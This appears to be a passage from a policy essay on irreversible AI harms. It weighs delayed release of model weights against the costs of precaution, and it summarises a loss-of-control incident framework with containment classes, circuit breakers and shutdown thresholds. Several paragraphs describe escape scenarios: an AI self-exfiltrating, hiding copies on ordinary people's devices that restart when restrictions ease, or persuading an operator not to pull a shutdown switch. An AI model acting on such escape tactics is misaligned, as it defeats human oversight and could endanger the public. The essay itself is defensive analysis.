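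The advantage shrinks if the developer can't reliably revoke access. A 10 per cent chance that somebody steals the weights and uses them as if the developer had published them would lower the figure from 6 to 4.2. Part of the value of keeping weights private therefore depends on guarding them well.

Releasing a dangerous model could still do more harm than good even if, as some developers argue, a rival will soon publish an equally dangerous one. The rival's release would bring most of the gains as well as most of the harm, so the developer's own release would add less of both. Waiting also gives hospitals and banks a few more months to improve their defences.

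### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for waiting depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whether or not anyone acts. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the case in which people can learn only by making the irreversible commitment, with the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The advantage of waiting may then disappear.

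AI falls between the two. Many faults appear only in real use, as OpenAI concluded after its sycophantic update, so a developer may learn little from a model it keeps in the laboratory. Giving users access that can be revoked lets the developer learn from real use without a permanent commitment. This doesn't show what thousands of strangers would do with modified copies, but the developer can approximate that by letting outside testers retrain the model on the developer's servers.

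A developer that delays publication should therefore name the test or observation that could change its decision. If it can't name one, the delay is useful only if publishing will become safer in the meantime, for example because software companies are fixing the flaws the model can exploit.

### Loss of control that is costly or impossible to reverse

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, bases its classification on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need plans for stopping the system, removing the threat and recovering. No response plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so people have to act before the situation reaches that point.

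Gruetzemacher divides the serious cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control involves no opponent; many AI agents might, for example, react to one another faster than people can follow. Such accidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. Adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against its operators, calls for a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

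| Class of containment | What responders restrict | Consequence of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system or, at most, one data centre | Local disruption that a developer can handle alone |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over large areas | Loss of medical, food and water supplies, probably for billions of people |

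The framework's most hopeful claim is that people can move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by hardening infrastructure. A system can't keep control permanently if it depends on things that people can still switch off. Gruetzemacher suggests building a check into robots' hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control. Power stations would keep a physical shutdown that no hacker can bypass, and restarting them would require two people to authorise it in person.

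These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't remove, so no one has to outwit a superintelligent system. They also work whatever the cause of the incident. In the formula for dividing effort, they lower the irreversible share, which extra analysis or response can't do.

The first of three remaining weaknesses is that the plan starts by identifying *all* the ways control could become impossible to regain and, like any other hazard analysis, it can miss some. Gruetzemacher expects the list to need many experts and continual revision, and doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

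The mathematical limits may also be weaker than they look. The proposal assumes that systems secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker. The weaknesses AI found in internet cryptography are a reason to doubt this. A switch that a person has to pull is safer than a coded permission in this respect, though an AI system might still persuade the person not to pull it.

Finally, hardening in one country does little if an AI system can survive in another. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework barely addresses international coordination and omits detection. The proposal is also untested.

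Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, uses a different scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and sorted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. A "deviation" causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Gruetzemacher's "impossible" class is wider because it also includes outcomes where people lose control for ever but survive. The wider class is more useful for planning, since a response team could do nothing in either case.

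### When containment does lasting harm

Stopping an AI system can itself kill people. Patients can die if a hospital loses power for a week, and restoring the power doesn't reverse those deaths. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that responders use a class of containment only when the incident would do more damage than the containment.

Officials will have to decide on weak evidence whether a power shutdown is justified. Suppose a shutdown would do 5 units of harm and a permanent loss of control 100. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss was above 5 per cent. If it would work only half the time, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. A shutdown might fail because data centres have backup power, as Colgan and colleagues pointed out. If stocks of food and backup supplies for hospitals halved the harm from the shutdown, the threshold would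 fall back to 5 per cent.

Preparing for the consequences of a shutdown makes it reasonable to act earlier. Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food, medicine and electricity, and thinks leaders who expect a shutdown to be survivable are more likely to order one when they need to. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is speculative, since it depends on how the system weighs its chances.

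Ending the shutdown is also difficult. An adversarial system could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, with a program that restarts it once the news reports that restrictions are easing. If officials restore the network before removing those copies, the emergency begins again, but if they wait until they are certain the copies are gone, the shutdown could last for months and do more damage than the incident. The damage a shutdown can do is also the reason not to automate the largest ones, where a single false alarm could be catastrophic.

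### The permanent costs of precaution

Wildavsky worried that precautions use up money people need for their health, which led him to a minimum test for safety rules. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, he wanted every rule to save more people than it kills.

Delaying a model's release can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, so a six-month delay would lose 500 lives. If releasing it immediately carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, the expected loss is also 500 lives. The delay would then save as many lives as it loses only if it removed the danger completely. If the extra analysis had a 50% chance of catching the hazard, the delay would save an expected 250 lives and lose 500.

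Environmental economists have faced the same problem. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But equipment to prevent pollution is a sunk cost, meaning the money can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better information. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) notes that sunk costs often have the larger effect.

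Some AI precautions are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that delays publishing its model's weights for three months can still publish them afterward. A country that rebuilds its power stations to include physical shutdowns can't recover the money if the danger never comes. Where the evidence is weak, temporary precautions should therefore come first.

Delay also postpones the small failures that Wildavsky thinks people learn from. This is a good argument against banning limited releases but a poor one for publishing weights, since a developer can learn from a release it can withdraw.

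The calculation about lives treats all deaths alike, and Bostrom would object that this leaves out the future. People can assess the harm from a mistaken delay and change the rule, but nobody could do so after an existential catastrophe, and every later generation would be lost as well. The objection is strong, but without some limit it would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster. A sensible limit is to ask for a step-by-step account of how the hazard would lead to permanent loss, with each step open to challenge.

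### Does permanent harm always favour analysis?

The formula for dividing effort favours hazard analysis when harm is lasting and few surprises are likely. But the worst dangers are often the least familiar, because people have rarely encountered them. A Cato Institute review of Wildavsky's book suggested relying on a general capacity to respond when a technology is unfamiliar. That advice is least helpful when the technology could also be catastrophic, because analysis may miss the danger and a response may come too late.

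Apollo Research argues that no one could show in advance that a highly capable AI system has no unknown failure modes, a standard that "no complex technology has yet met". It therefore recommends controlling what surrounds the system, including where people use it, which tools it has and what it may do without asking. It also advises delaying the point at which a single fault could lead to a catastrophe and, in some cases, not deploying a system at all. These measures do not require a complete list of hazards.

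Permanent harm can also raise the value of a fast response. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet set up copies that people can't reach. Suppose the window is equally likely to last any length of time up to 48 hours. Cutting the time a team needs to stop the system from 36 hours to 12 would then raise its chance of acting in time from 25 to 75 per cent. OpenAI's alert in July came long after such a window would have closed.

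The timing of the irreversible step matters more than the size of the harm. When someone chooses the moment, as with publishing weights or putting an AI system in charge of a power grid, the developer can postpone the step until the hazard analysis is finished, or decide not to take it. Hazard analysis should come first in these cases, because little done afterwards will help. When an unplanned escape makes the harm permanent, faster detection and a tested way to cut the system off deserve a larger share of the effort.

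Analysts can still prepare for unplanned escapes by listing what an escaped system would need to survive. Gruetzemacher names data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Responders can use such a list even if the escape takes everyone by surprise.
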